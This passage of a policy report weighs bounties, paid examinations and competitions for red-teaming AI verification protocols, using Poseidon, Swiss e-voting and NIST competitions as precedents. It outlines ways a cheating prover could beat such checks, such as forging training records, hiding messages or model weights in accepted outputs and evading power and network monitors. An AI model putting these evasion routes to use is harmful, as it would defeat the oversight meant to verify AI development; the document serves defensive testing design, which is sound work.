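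A follow-on contest from August 2026 has the most useful design for AI verification. Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) explains that the organisers fix one version of the problem and entrants try to prove a higher minimum level of security for it, with a target of 128 bits. A program checks that each entry proves the required theorem, and the proof checker Lean verifies each step. Accepted proofs become public, so later entrants can build on them. Because the contest rewards proofs of security, every accepted entry adds to the evidence that the cryptographic design is sound, while an unclaimed bounty adds very little.

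### A winning condition for AI verification

A judge can check a Poseidon solution by running the function once. In AI verification, the entrant has to get a false claim accepted, so the judge also needs to know that the claim is false. If the protocol is meant to prove that somebody did work that takes a lot of compute, the entrant must also have used less compute than the work requires. The table lists suggested winning conditions for the main families of protocol.

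| Type of check | What the entrant must produce | How the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | An accepted proof of an output that the committed model does not give | Run the verifier, then run the model |
| Recomputation with a tolerance | Accepted outputs that carry a secret message | Choose the message after entries close, then try to recover it from the outputs |
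| Proof-of-learning | A program that forges an accepted training record | Run the program with less computing power than honest training needs |
| Network taps and power sensors | Undeclared work that the monitors miss | Observe everything on a real test cluster |

Zero-knowledge proofs are the easiest of these to offer a bounty for, since the judge needs only ordinary software and a small model. For proof-of-learning, the judge has to run the forgery program itself, because an entrant could secretly do the honest training and then claim to have forged the record with little compute. Judging attacks on taps and sensors requires a cluster and staff, so a bounty for them could cost much more to run than it pays out.

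An organiser could also offer prizes for attacks on reduced instances of an AI verification protocol, with fewer random challenges, a wider tolerance or a smaller model, and raise the prize as the settings approach those of the real system. The results may not extend to the real system, though. Attacks on weakened versions of Poseidon produced good data about those versions, but researchers still disagreed with the designers' estimates for stronger ones. Similarly, an attack that needs a very wide tolerance may reveal nothing about a protocol's security with a narrow one.

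The organiser also has to keep the target unchanged. The cryptographer Léo Perrin, one of Bariant's co-authors on the 2022 paper, complained in a discussion of Poseidon (*EIP-5988*) that analysts were used to studying a single cipher or a few versions of it, whereas the new hash functions come in a great many versions. A recomputation protocol has even more settings, including the model, the chip, the number format and the threshold. A bounty should fix one combination and pay for breaks of it, even if the designers have since changed it.

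### Thresholds and lucky winners

A protocol that samples records accepts some false claims by chance, about 4% of them in the example from the first section. An entrant who made 25 attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one false claim accepted without having found a flaw. The bounty should therefore require a success rate far above the rate expected by chance. If entrants had to get a false claim accepted in at least 10 of 20 fresh trials, an entrant relying on luck alone would succeed less than once in 600 million tries.

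Numerical noise creates a similar problem for checks that accept near matches. An entrant's outputs may fall just inside the threshold on one chip and outside it on another, and the two sides will then argue about the prize. They can avoid this by naming the hardware in advance and repeating the test on new prompts. The rules should also specify how often honest provers must pass. Otherwise, a designer could protect the prize money by tightening the threshold until the protocol rejected honest provers as well as cheats, and then advertise that nobody had beaten it.

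### Buyers who pay more

A state that wants to hide a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars could easily outbid a prize of $512,000. A larger prize might sway an undecided analyst, but no sponsor can count on outbidding a government. Most academics, however, are not selling to intelligence agencies and would otherwise work on something else. A modest prize plus a publication may be enough to persuade them to attempt the cryptanalysis instead.

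Reduced instances have an advantage here, because a state has little use for an attack that works only on a weakened protocol. The finder loses nothing by claiming the prize, and the designers get a warning while the full version is still safe. This no longer holds near full strength, where somebody who wins an intermediate level and sees how to extend the attack could publish the first part and sell the rest. The 2021 bounties required winners to deliver a technical report within a month and to publish it and their code. This lets other analysts look for the extension too, and a secret buyer will pay less for a flaw that others may soon find.

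### Entrants from rival states

The strongest attackers of a treaty protocol may work for governments. One member of Bak's team listed the French defence procurement agency as an affiliation, so working for a government does not necessarily keep a cryptanalyst out of a public bounty. But France and the Ethereum Foundation are not adversaries, whereas American or Chinese officials might forbid their experts to help the other side's programme. Sanctions could also stop a sponsor from paying a winner.

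Ethereum Foundation's *Poseidon Short Term Grants* (2026) requires identity checks, a signed agreement and public results, and bars Poseidon's designers from applying. Excluding designers makes sense for a treaty protocol as well, but if both states helped to write it, this could rule out many of the people who understand it. Identity checks may deter analysts who don't want to reveal their identity to a foreign government.

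Both states could pay into a fund held by a neutral body, which would judge entries without revealing the entrants' names to either government. It would also have to send each valid attack to both governments simultaneously. If one government ran the bounty alone, it would receive every working attack first and could use it to cheat before the other knew the protocol was broken.

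## What can grants and paid examinations do that bounties cannot?

Even a neutral bounty fund would pay only the analysts who broke something. The rest would go unpaid, and most people with the right skills can earn a salary elsewhere. A sponsor can instead pay analysts for their time, through a grant or a commission. A grant supports research that the analyst proposes, while a commission is a contract to examine a named system and report on it.

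### Who bears the risk of finding nothing

Suppose a bounty offers $40,000, and an analyst needs 300 hours to learn the specification and try the most promising attacks. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the protocol contains a serious flaw, and a 40% chance that she would find it if it does. That gives her a 20% chance of winning, so she can expect $8,000 on average, or about $27 an hour, and less if someone else might report the flaw first. A paid examination at $100 an hour would pay her $30,000 whatever she found, and the bounty would have to be $150,000 to match that on average.

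A bounty also becomes less attractive as confidence in the protocol grows. If other people's failed attacks have lowered the chance of a flaw to 10%, the same analyst can expect to earn only about $5 an hour. A state about to sign an agreement may want one more team to examine the protocol at this stage, and it will probably have to pay for their time.

Paying by the hour also buys work that a bounty doesn't reward. The analyst can read the dull parts of the specification, ask about passages that make no sense, and record which attacks failed and how long she spent on them. A verifier needs this record to judge how strongly a lack of reported attacks suggests that the protocol is secure. However, the sponsor risks paying a weak or idle analyst, which a bounty avoids by paying only for a working attack.

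Paying people for their time can also produce new analysts, whereas the Poseidon prizes seem to have gone mainly to established ones. The Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes six months of stipends for 17 recipients with a record of useful security work. One recipient ran training courses whose students went on to report more than 110 vulnerabilities in auditing contests. Another team built a framework for testing the five main programs that run Ethereum's network, and found 14 bugs. The funder reported these results itself, and most of the bugs were probably easier to find than a flaw in a protocol's design. The stipends also paid for a book, a browser extension and investigations of North Korean IT workers, so a sponsor who wants a particular protocol examined should say so in the contract.

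### What paid reviewers missed in Switzerland

The best-documented case of paid examination is that of the e-voting system run by Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service. This niche protocol handles votes in national referendums. Swiss Post is the only supplier left, and few people are qualified to review the protocol.

The system has to prove that the result is correct without revealing how anyone voted. Each voter receives a sheet of secret codes by post, one for each possible answer. After she votes online, the system sends back the codes for her choices, and if they don't match her sheet, something has changed her vote. Several servers then shuffle the encrypted votes in turn before decryption, to hide whose they are. Each server must provide a zero-knowledge proof that it did not alter or replace any votes. Like an AI verification protocol, the system is supposed to detect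 cheating by someone who controls some of the machines.

On 7 February 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a new version of its online voting system, as the law required. Reviewers had already certified this version. From 25 February to 24 March, the public could try to break into the system for rewards of 100 to 50,000 Swiss francs (CHF), according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. About 3,200 people from 137 countries signed up. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that they submitted 173 findings, of which officials confirmed 16, all in the lowest category.

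People who read the published code found the serious flaws. On 12 March, 33 days after the code was published, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that an insider with certain secret values could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. On 25 March, their *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019) showed that a cheating decryption service could prove a false result. By the end of the test, readers of the code had submitted 84 findings, three of them critical. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the 19 May vote.

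The contrast is partly because most participants in the public test were trying to get into a server, while Lewis and colleagues asked what a dishonest server could prove. A sponsor who counted participants would have thought the system had received a great deal of scrutiny, although very little of it may have gone into the mathematics.

One of the flaws also affected an older version that four cantons had used since 2016. It had gone unreported for about three years in a system without published code, then surfaced within weeks of publication. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because exploiting this flaw would have produced invalid votes that officials would have noticed on decryption.

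The case suggests that paying for reviews is not enough. The rules before 2019 already required cantons to arrange independent reviews, and highly specialised cryptographers were supposed to check the protocol. The Swiss Federal Chancellery concluded in its 2020 report on the affair, *Neuausrichtung und Wiederaufnahme der Versuche*, that the existing controls and certification had failed to detect the flaws. The people who found them appear not to have been working for a commission or a prize. They had university or non-profit posts, access to the code, and a legal right to study it and publish what they found.

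### Examinations since 2021

In response, the Swiss national government took over commissioning the reviews in July 2021, as it announced in *Federal government launches examination of new e-voting system* (2021). The change matters because a canton that wants to offer e-voting has a reason to hope for a favourable review. The Chancellery had also hired two of the critics, Pereira and Teague, who were among the experts it paid to examine the older system after the 2019 discoveries. That examination found more flaws.

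The first full examination of the redesigned Swiss e-voting system ran from July 2021 to February 2022. Several experts worked on each of four areas: the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its operation, and attempted break-ins. The Federal Chancellery's *E-voting* (2022) reports that all the break-in attempts failed, but that the protocol reviewers found flaws and said some security-critical parts were too poorly documented to judge.

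One of those complaints led to a serious discovery. The examiners pointed out that the specification did not explain how the system's components checked who had sent a message. Swiss Post's own team followed this up and found that an attacker who controlled several components could invalidate a vote without the voter noticing, although the canton's later checks would have caught it. An outsider who noticed the missing explanation could hardly have claimed a large bounty for it, because a gap in the specification is not an attack.

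Swiss law also requires a permanent bounty. Swiss Post's *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system* describes five high-severity findings from the redesigned system, which the table summarises.

| Date | Who found it | What was at risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Thomas Haines | Codes that assure voters their vote went through | €7,500 |
| June 2021 | Pierrick Gaudry, Véronique Cortier and Alexandre Debant | Secrecy of votes | €40,000 |
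| September 2021 | Ruben Santamarta | Set-up of the vote on an offline computer | €15,000 |
| October 2021 | Swiss Post, following up the commissioned examination | Validity of a vote | None |
| August 2023 | Florian Moser | A safeguard against running a command twice (other safeguards prevented an attack) | €10,000 |

Four of the five came through the bounty, so the Swiss record does not show that commissions find more flaws, but it does suggest that the bounty relied on expertise that others had paid for. Haines worked on the 2019 flaws with Lewis, Pereira and Teague, won the first of these rewards, and then joined Pereira and Teague in the commissioned examination. If a small group does much of the examining under every scheme, adding another may only move the same people between schemes.

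According to the Bundeskanzlei's latest risk assessment (2026), the bounty had received 1,108 reports by 30 March 2026, six of them high severity, and had paid out €244,900, or about €220 per report. This figure can't be converted into a cost per expert-hour, because nobody has published how long the finders worked and their employers probably paid for much of that time.

Swiss Post also holds a public break-in test each year. In 2024 it raised the rewards, to as much as CHF 250,000 for manipulating votes undetected. It paid out CHF 4,500 that year, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024), and €500 the next, according to its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025). In July 2026 it paid about CHF 38,000 for six confirmed findings out of 85. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that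 one finding was of high severity, but threatened the availability of the voting server rather than the votes. The top reward was the same in all three tests, so it does not explain why the payouts differed so much.

The commissioned examinations show more clearly than bounties do what somebody checked. An infrastructure audit published by the Swiss Federal Chancellery took 180 hours, including writing the report. The auditors interviewed staff, read documents, applied 73 criteria, and found 24 cases where Swiss Post did not comply. This was a checklist audit rather than cryptanalysis, but readers can see how long it took and what it covered. The total cost of the examinations since 2021 is unclear.

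The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists ten rounds of examination reports published between April 2022 and May 2026. A full examination has to take place every two to three years, with narrower ones when Swiss Post makes changes. The law also caps e-voting at 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the country's. In March 2026 about 49,000 people received e-voting material, not counting the canton of Basel-Stadt. The cap limits the damage from a flaw that reviewers have missed and makes an attack less worthwhile. States could similarly start by using an AI verification protocol in a few data centres, where a missed flaw would not yet make the whole agreement fail.

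Security reviews do not cover everything. In Basel-Stadt's vote of 8 March 2026, officials could not decrypt the electronic ballot box, so they could not count its votes. The canton has suspended e-voting until the end of the year. The decryption failure was one of completeness rather than soundness. Two states would have to decide in advance how to treat an honest prover that failed in the same way.

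After five years of commissioned examinations, Switzerland's Bundeskanzlei still lists a shortage of independent experts among the five risks it watches most closely. It considers a shortage unlikely given its current measures, but serious if it happens. Switzerland has a legal mandate, a national budget and a system in regular use. AI verification has fewer of these advantages and needs more kinds of expert.

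### A testbed that separates builders from attackers

Lucid Computing's adversarial testbed applies some of the same ideas to AI verification. Lucid plans to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute. The servers will run real workloads, and over 18 months the project will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model is loaded.

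The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan. Lucid does not review the plan in advance, so it can't prepare for particular tests or steer the attackers away from weak spots. Lucid builds the system and repairs what the attackers break. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on rules for publishing the results, including negative ones. The institute also runs the cluster, which makes the exercise more realistic because a cheating prover would control the building too.

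Lucid's acceptance targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10% of benchmark values, detecting if somebody moves the chips or if network traffic exceeds an agreed limit, and fixing every serious vulnerability that the tests uncover. The last target is easier to meet if the attackers are less skilled, because Lucid only has to fix what they find. Readers of the results will therefore need to know how many hours the attackers spent and which skills they had, but Lucid's announcement doesn't include this information.

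Lucid acknowledges that sixteen chips are far from a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to extend the design to a hundred thousand. The testbed can't detect undeclared chips, and it can measure and limit side-channel leaks but not eliminate them. Lucid writes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The first configuration also relies mainly on attestation and telemetry. Lucid plans to build a recomputation system for the attackers as well, but hasn't said how much of the 18 months will go to it. Amodo, writing after July 2026, gives no results from the testbed.

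### Who is paying for AI verification

*AViD Workshop 2026* lists the main funding calls that opened in mid-2026. The workshop's organisers offered research grants with quick decisions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, announced an incubator for people who want to found or join organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, asked for proposals on AI verification and evaluation. Each winner gets $10,000 and help finding more money and a team.

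Nobody seems to have published how much of this money is for attacking protocols and how much is for building them. The questions covered by the AViD grants include how to test mechanisms against evasion, so some of the grants may pay for attacks. The incubator and the think tank's proposals seem better suited to people who want to build. A $10,000 award would buy 100 hours at $100 an hour, which may be enough to plan an examination but not to carry out a thorough one.

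Government money is also hard to trace. The institute that hosts Lucid's testbed is the clearest example of public funding for attack work, but Lucid has not published the budget. The July 2026 letter from leading AI figures to the US government could lead to much more public funding. Amodo's response to the letter cites Project Vela, the US programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests, as an example of the ambition required, but it does not mention any new government programme or sum of money for AI verification.

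A funder could easily report attack work as a separate budget line, to show how a grant is split between building a system and attacking it. Otherwise a grant for a verification system "with red-teaming" may pay for 18 months of engineering and a hurried week of attacks at the end.

### What $500,000 buys

Experts' hourly rates vary widely, so the table assumes two. The lower might cover a university researcher and the higher a specialist firm, but neither is based on an actual quote. The team has three members, each of whom needs 200 hours to learn the specification and write the report. As in the earlier model, the protocol has a 50% chance of containing one flaw, which takes an average of 2,000 hours to find.

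| | At $100 an hour | At $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours bought | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| Hours left for attacks | 4,400 | 1,067 |
| Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | 89% | 41% |
| Chance that it exists if the team finds nothing | 10% | 37% |

Tripling the rate cuts the time left for attacks to less than a quarter, because the team has to learn the protocol at either rate. The expensive analysts would need to be about four times as productive to make up for this. That is possible, since someone who has broken three similar systems may find a flaw in a day that a newcomer would miss in a month. But a sponsor should ask for evidence of such a record before paying the higher rate.

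At the lower rate, $500,000, the price of a modest research project, would buy more attack work than the 3,600 hours a year guessed earlier for the whole field. But if the sponsor divided the money equally among five protocols, each with its own team of three, each team would have 400 hours left for attacks and an 18% chance of finding a flaw. At the higher rate, the money would run out before anyone had finished learning the specifications.

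The figures depend on the sponsor finding three available people. The Poseidon initiative's $160,000 for short-term grants would pay for 1,600 hours at the lower rate of $100 an hour, but specialists already knew Poseidon's design. For recomputation or proof-of-learning, the sponsor might have to pay people to spend much longer learning the design, or wait for the right people to finish other work.

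### Problems with paid scrutiny

Whoever pays for a review usually chooses the reviewer, and a reviewer who wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass the client. Anderson's low opinion of vendor-paid evaluators rests on this sort of conflict. In the Swiss case the government commissions the reviews, which removes part of the conflict but not all of it, since the government also wants its e-voting trials to succeed. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, the Chancellery again hired the auditing firm OCD CH for a full audit in 2025. A returning team needs less time to learn the system but may miss the same things twice, though the Chancellery did add new requirements to the audit. For a treaty protocol, each state could choose its own team and have no veto over the other's.

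The sponsor may also find it hard to tell whether a team that reports nothing has worked well. It can test the team by planting several flaws in a copy of the protocol and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds most of them, the sponsor has more reason to trust a report of no flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the test will probably overstate the team's skill, but it is better than relying on reputation.

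Contracts can also stop analysts from publishing. Anyone who got the 2019 code through Swiss Post's official channel had to accept a non-disclosure agreement. *How not to prove your election outcome*, the later joint paper on the flaws by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, quotes the agreement's rule that nobody could publish a vulnerability until 45 days after the last communication about it with the owners. Read literally, the rule would restart the 45 days with each new exchange, so an owner could delay publication by continuing to write. The researchers avoided the agreement by using copies circulating online, and then agreed with Swiss Post and the Chancellery on when to publish. A contract for an AI verification protocol should count the waiting period from the first report instead.

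States may still insist on keeping some findings secret, especially those about a facility's security. They could publish how many hours the analysts worked, which parts they examined and how many serious flaws they found, without giving details. This would give outsiders some basis for judging the protocol, though they would have to trust the people who compiled the figures.

Finally, analysts leave when the money runs out. The ETH Rangers stipends lasted six months, and Lucid's project is due to last 18 months. An agreement between states might last for decades, during which its designers will change the protocol and new attacks will appear. If the original team has left, the sponsor has to pay somebody else to learn the system.

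The Swiss cycle of repeated examinations is one answer, and a smaller sponsor could copy it with a retainer. At $100 an hour, the sponsor could spend $320,000 of its $500,000 on a first examination and keep $180,000 to pay each of the three analysts for 200 hours a year over the next three years. The first examination would then have a 73% chance of finding the flaw instead of 89%, but the sponsor would still have people who know the protocol when the designers change it.

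## Would a dedicated competition attract enough analysts?

A sponsor that can't pay analysts by the hour could run a competition instead. Teams submit designs and attack each other's, and the organiser picks a winner from those that survive. The US government chose AES this way, and many of the people who attacked the entries were academics who already had salaries.

### How a competition works

NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for a new hash function, SHA-3, in 2007 with a call that set out what the function had to do and how NIST would judge it. Teams had until October 2008 to send in a specification, working code and their own security analysis. NIST received 64 submissions and accepted the 51 that met its formal requirements. Anyone could then attack them and publish the results. NIST cut the field to 14 in July 2009 and to five finalists in December 2010. In October 2012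 it chose a function called Keccak, which became a federal standard in 2015.

Each cut is meant to concentrate the attackers on fewer designs. The counts in the table come from *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024), a critical survey of how well these procedures work. Bernstein organised CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that both hide a message and reveal tampering. NIST ran its lightweight competition to find similar ciphers for small devices such as sensors.

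| Competition | Entries in the first round | Entries left after each cut | Months from deadline to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 | 5, 1 | 28 |
| SHA-3 | 51 | 14, 5, 1 | 48 |
| CAESAR | 56 | 29, 15, 7, 6 | 59 |
| NIST lightweight | 56 | 32, 10, 1 | 48 |

### Why experts take part

Entrants have a reason to attack each other's designs, since a successful attack removes a competitor and can be published as a paper. Christoph Dobraunig co-designed Ascon, which won the lightweight competition, and ISAP, another finalist. He also co-wrote attacks on two rival entries, ORANGE and Pyjamask (Sönmez Turan, McKay and colleagues, 2021, *Status Report on the Second Round of the NIST Lightweight Cryptography Standardization*). Bernstein co-designed one entry, Gimli, and co-wrote a critical analysis of another, COMET. Both might have attacked other people's ciphers anyway, but an entrant has already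 studied the problem and can start sooner than an outsider.

Rivalry also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Bernstein warns that if an organiser marked down every entry that somebody called risky, competitors would make superficial accusations. In the lightweight competition, one analyst suggested that an entry called KNOT was weaker than its designers claimed, but later conceded that his calculations were wrong.

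The main prize is adoption, because a designer whose cipher becomes a standard can expect engineers to build it into products for decades. According to NIST, its standard based on Ascon came out in August 2025, more than six years after the deadline for entries.

### How evenly analysts spread their work

Nobody seems to have published how many hours analysts spent on each entry in any of these competitions. The closest substitute is Sönmez Turan and colleagues' list of outside analyses for the 32 candidates in the second round of the lightweight competition. The table shows six of them.

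| Candidate | Outside analysis by July 2021 | Reached the final ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ascon | Significant, with about a dozen papers cited | Yes |
| GIFT-COFB | Many studies of its underlying cipher | Yes |
| TinyJAMBU | Outsiders put its security margin at about 12% | Yes |
| Gimli | Several in-depth studies | No |
| Pyjamask | Relatively little | No |
| Saturnin | None available | No |

NIST favoured candidates with significant outside analysis, but it also gave credit for security proofs and well-understood design principles. An entry that outsiders had not analysed could therefore advance if its design followed such principles. Sönmez Turan and colleagues do not say that Pyjamask or Saturnin lost for lack of analysis, and both had other problems. Pyjamask came last of ten candidates in one hardware comparison, and Saturnin's design made it slower than many rivals.

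Candidates that received a lot of attention didn't always succeed either. Analysts found ways to distinguish Gimli's full core function from a random one, and NIST said such results raised concerns about some candidates. In the SHA-3 competition, NIST chose Keccak, though it acknowledged that three other finalists had received deeper analysis.

Designers made the analysts' job harder by offering several versions of their ciphers. The 32 lightweight candidates included 89 versions for encryption and 19 for hashing. Early cuts can also remove an entry before anyone has studied it. The first lightweight round ran from April to August 2019 and eliminated 24 candidates.

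### How much risk a competition removes

Bernstein thinks many attacks take years to appear because there are too few people to find them. Only a limited number of experts are able and willing to do public cryptanalysis, and every competition creates new designs for them to examine. He doubts that each design gets more analysis per year than it would have without a competition. He also acknowledges that gathering experts around one subject may produce breakthroughs, or may only lead them to repeat each other's work.

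Even the AES competition, probably the best known, gave analysts little time at the end. NIST allowed nine months for final comments on the five finalists and announced the winner five months later. A group of European cryptographers called the effort on the finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years (about 30,000 hours, at 1,800 hours a year) that IBM had spent on the older cipher DES.

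Some winners have failed. The European competition eSTREAM recommended eight ciphers in 2008 and withdrew one five months later, after researchers broke it. Bernstein uses invented numbers to show why this can happen. Suppose that of 1,000 designs, analysts break 100 within three years and another ten over the following 12 years. A competition that picks at random from the 900 survivors after three years has about a 1.1% chance of choosing one of those ten, and a higher chance of choosing a flawed design if some flaws take even longer to surface.

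Bernstein proposes setting simpler security goals, keeping track of the attacks that experts have not yet explored, and allowing more time. CAESAR ran a year longer than planned, partly because cryptanalysts asked for an extension. By January 2024, almost five years after the result, nobody had publicly broken any of its six winners. Bernstein cautions that this does not guarantee that analysts have found the best attacks.

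### Does AI verification meet the conditions?

Entrants need a common claim to prove, or the organiser can't compare their entries, and AI verification does not yet have one. The research topics in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* range from confidential evaluation of models to detecting hidden training runs and changes to deployed systems, so an organiser would have to choose a claim. The most promising is probably that a declared model produced a given answer, since zkLLM, TOPLOC and DiFR all address some version of it.

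A stable specification is easier to arrange, because the competition's rules can forbid changes during a round. This stability should also attract cryptanalysts who are waiting for the designs to settle.

A dedicated competition may not attract enough teams. At least five groups have published ways to check inference, but the SHA-3 competition could draw on a research community that had designed hash functions for decades. A new competition would also have to vie for cryptanalysts with NIST's search for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of public analysis, nine candidates advanced to the third round of that search, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. Those candidates may end up protecting much of the internet, which makes them more attractive to analyze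 than protocols with few users.

CAESAR gives some reason for optimism about the prize. It attracted 56 entries, although it ended in a list of recommended ciphers rather than an official standard. Ascon, its first choice for small devices, later won NIST's competition. But CAESAR's entrants could hope that software companies would adopt their ciphers, and AI verification has no comparable market. The best available substitute may be a promise from a pilot project, such as Amodo's, to install the winner. Academics would also want a respected conference to publish the attacks, including those on losing entries.

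### An organiser that rivals would accept

The history of DES explains why a state would object to a competition run by its rival. The US National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, called for designs in 1973. IBM's design won, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) later denied that his agency had tampered with it. Bernstein quotes an internal NSA history that describes something closer to a joint project. NSA worked with the Bureau before the competition opened and with IBM before IBM submitted its design. It strengthened parts of the cipher but pushed to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. NSA wanted a standard strong enough to resist most attackers but weak enough for a very well-equipped one to break.

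Excluding intelligence agencies would not solve this, because they could secretly hire consultants to enter for them. CAESAR made every team explain its design choices, describe how someone could hide a weakness in the cipher, and declare that it had hidden none. A dishonest team could sign the declaration, but it would still need a convincing reason for each choice, and competitors would have a strong motive to look for gaps in its explanations.

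The organiser could partly model its selection committee on CAESAR's. The 17 long-serving members of that committee worked in ten countries, at universities, companies and a French government agency, but none of the affiliations Bernstein lists was in China. In a competition meant to support a treaty between the United States and China, each government could nominate the same number of experts, and members from other countries could hold the deciding votes.

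The committee would also have to explain its choice, because rival states are unlikely to accept a winner without reasons. CAESAR's committee based its decisions on published analyses and threatened to disqualify anyone who lobbied its members in private, but it did not publish analyses of its own. Bernstein thought that requiring this would have discouraged experts from serving. A committee for rival states would probably have to publish more, so it would probably attract fewer volunteers.

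The AViD workshop could supply many of the entrants, but its format would not suit a competition, which needs a public record of who attacked which entry. The workshop was a closed event under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

### A workable competition

A first competition could cover only recomputation, since Amodo reported that nobody had begun red-teaming it. The prover would claim that a declared model, run once with declared settings, produced a given set of answers. The organiser would choose a small open model with about a billion weights, which fits on a single graphics card, and would fix the prompts, the settings and the random numbers used to pick each word. An honest prover would then have no control over the answers, which could vary only through small numerical differences between chips.

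Each team would submit a checking program and publish its code, so that anyone could practise attacking it at home. The program would have to accept at least 999 of every 1,000 honest sets of answers from two named types of chip, so that no team could win by rejecting nearly everything.

An attacker would submit two programs, a sender and a receiver, to smuggle a message past the checker. In each trial, the organiser's script would generate a random message of 10,000 bits and give it to the sender, which would hide it in 10,000 answers. The trial would succeed if the checker accepted the answers and the receiver recovered the whole message from them. An attack would count as a break if at least ten of 20 trials succeeded. Nobody could succeed by guessing 10,000 random bits, and the script would decide the result without a human judge.

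A limit of one hidden bit per answer would still let a prover smuggle out a model with a billion 16-bit weights over 16 billion answers. The organiser could set a tighter limit for a prover that handles more traffic than that. The test would not catch a prover that secretly ran a model that needs less compute, and detecting this would require a separate script. The competition also would not test the network taps or anything else in the building.

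The organiser could accept up to 12 entries for a first round of one year. Each team would have to examine two rival entries, assigned by lot, and publish what it tried and how many hours it spent. The committee would then choose four finalists and let each revise its design once, with a full list of changes. After a second year, the committee could recommend a winner or reject all four.

### How many analysts it would need

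If 40 experts each gave 200 hours a year, they would supply 8,000 hours a year. That is 667 hours for each of the 12 entries in the first round and 2,000 for each of the four finalists in the second, so a finalist would receive 2,667 hours in total. The table also covers higher and lower turnouts. As before, each entry has a 50% chance of containing one flaw, which takes an average of 2,000 hours to find.

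| Experts | Hours per entry, first round | Hours per finalist, second round | Chance of finding a finalist's flaw over both rounds | Chance that an unbroken finalist has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 167 | 500 | 28% | 42% |
| 20 | 333 | 1,000 | 49% | 34% |
| 40 | 667 | 2,000 | 74% | 21% |
| 80 | 1,333 | 4,000 | 93% | 6% |

Forty experts would contribute 8,000 hours, more than twice the 3,600 hours a year that we guessed for all current attack work on AI verification. The organiser would therefore have to attract cryptographers and machine-learning security researchers who don't work on AI verification yet. If only 20 experts joined, the organiser could accept six entries and choose two finalists, which would give each entry as many hours as in the larger competition.

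The calculation counts all 200 hours as attack work, but the earlier example of paid examination allowed 200 hours just to learn a protocol and write a report. At that rate, an expert would have no time left for attacks in the first year. The competition saves some of this time because all entries share a claim, a model and a test script. If an expert needs 60 hours to learn the shared parts and 50 more to understand each entry, studying two entries would leave 40 hours to attack them in the first year. The organiser should therefore limit the length of specifications and allow only one version of each design.

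Attention would probably be as uneven as in the lightweight competition. If four popular entries drew three-quarters of the first-round hours, the other eight would get 250 hours each. If one of those eight had a flaw, analysts would have only a 12% chance of finding it. The assigned examinations would give every entry at least 400 hours if each team spent 200 hours on each of its two rivals. A team could still rush its examination of a rival that it didn't think worth attacking, so the organiser might want to pay for this work.

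### Does a competition spread people too thin?

Bernstein's worry about spreading analysts across too many designs applies strongly here. Over two years the 40 experts would work 16,000 hours, but only a sixth of that would go to the winning protocol. In the model, if they spent all 16,000 hours on a single protocol, they would almost certainly find any flaw that takes 2,000 hours on average to find. But half the time they would find one, which would leave the sponsor with no protocol.

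A competition provides alternatives if one entry is flawed. With 667 hours of first-round analysis per entry, each unbroken entry has a 42% chance of containing a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all four finalists contain one is about 3%. But entries might share flaws. For example, twelve recomputation checks might all rely on the same mistaken assumption about numerical noise, in which case having twelve would not help much.

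Whether a competition is better than a commission depends on whether experts would work without extra pay. At $100 an hour, the 16,000 hours would cost $1.6 million, and each finalist would still get less than the 4,400 hours of attack work that $500,000 could buy for a single protocol. If states have already agreed on a design, a commission is the better choice. A competition makes more sense if there are several candidates and no favourite, and most analysts would take part for the publications and the chance of winning.

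### Speed and frozen designs

In the AES competition, NIST judged that a cipher called Serpent had a high security margin and Rijndael an adequate one. It chose Rijndael, and its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Bernstein argues that a competition for speed tends to favour designs with little protection against future attacks, because designers learn from past results and avoid adding safety margins that might get their entry eliminated. He thinks academics also have an incentive to keep systems close to breakable, because attacks on very cautious designs are harder to publish.

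Rijndael's smaller security margin has not led to a practical break of AES. However, its designers and NIST both wrongly claimed that it was safe against timing attacks, like the one that later exposed TETRA's ciphers. Fast AES software has been vulnerable to timing attacks ever since, and a larger margin would not have prevented this.

Teams would be more tempted to favour speed in AI verification, where people commonly object to whole families of protocols because checking takes too much computation. A recomputation team could reduce the computation by checking fewer numbers, or make its check more convenient by widening the tolerance. The organiser could set a limit on computation in advance, for example that a check may take no longer than the original run, and give no credit for being faster. Teams could then use everything within that limit to improve security.

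Freezing designs during a round also has drawbacks. The designers of HyENA, a lightweight candidate, proposed a repair before another researcher published a practical forgery attack, but NIST ruled this a design change and refused it until the next stage. HyENA did not reach the final. NIST also refused a repair to ORANGE. Other analysts later showed that forgery was easy against the repaired ORANGE if its authentication tags were too long, so Sönmez Turan and colleagues conclude that its security depends on limiting tag length. A quick fix can introduce a new weakness or leave one in place, which is a good argument for allowing revisions only between rounds and giving analysts time to study them.

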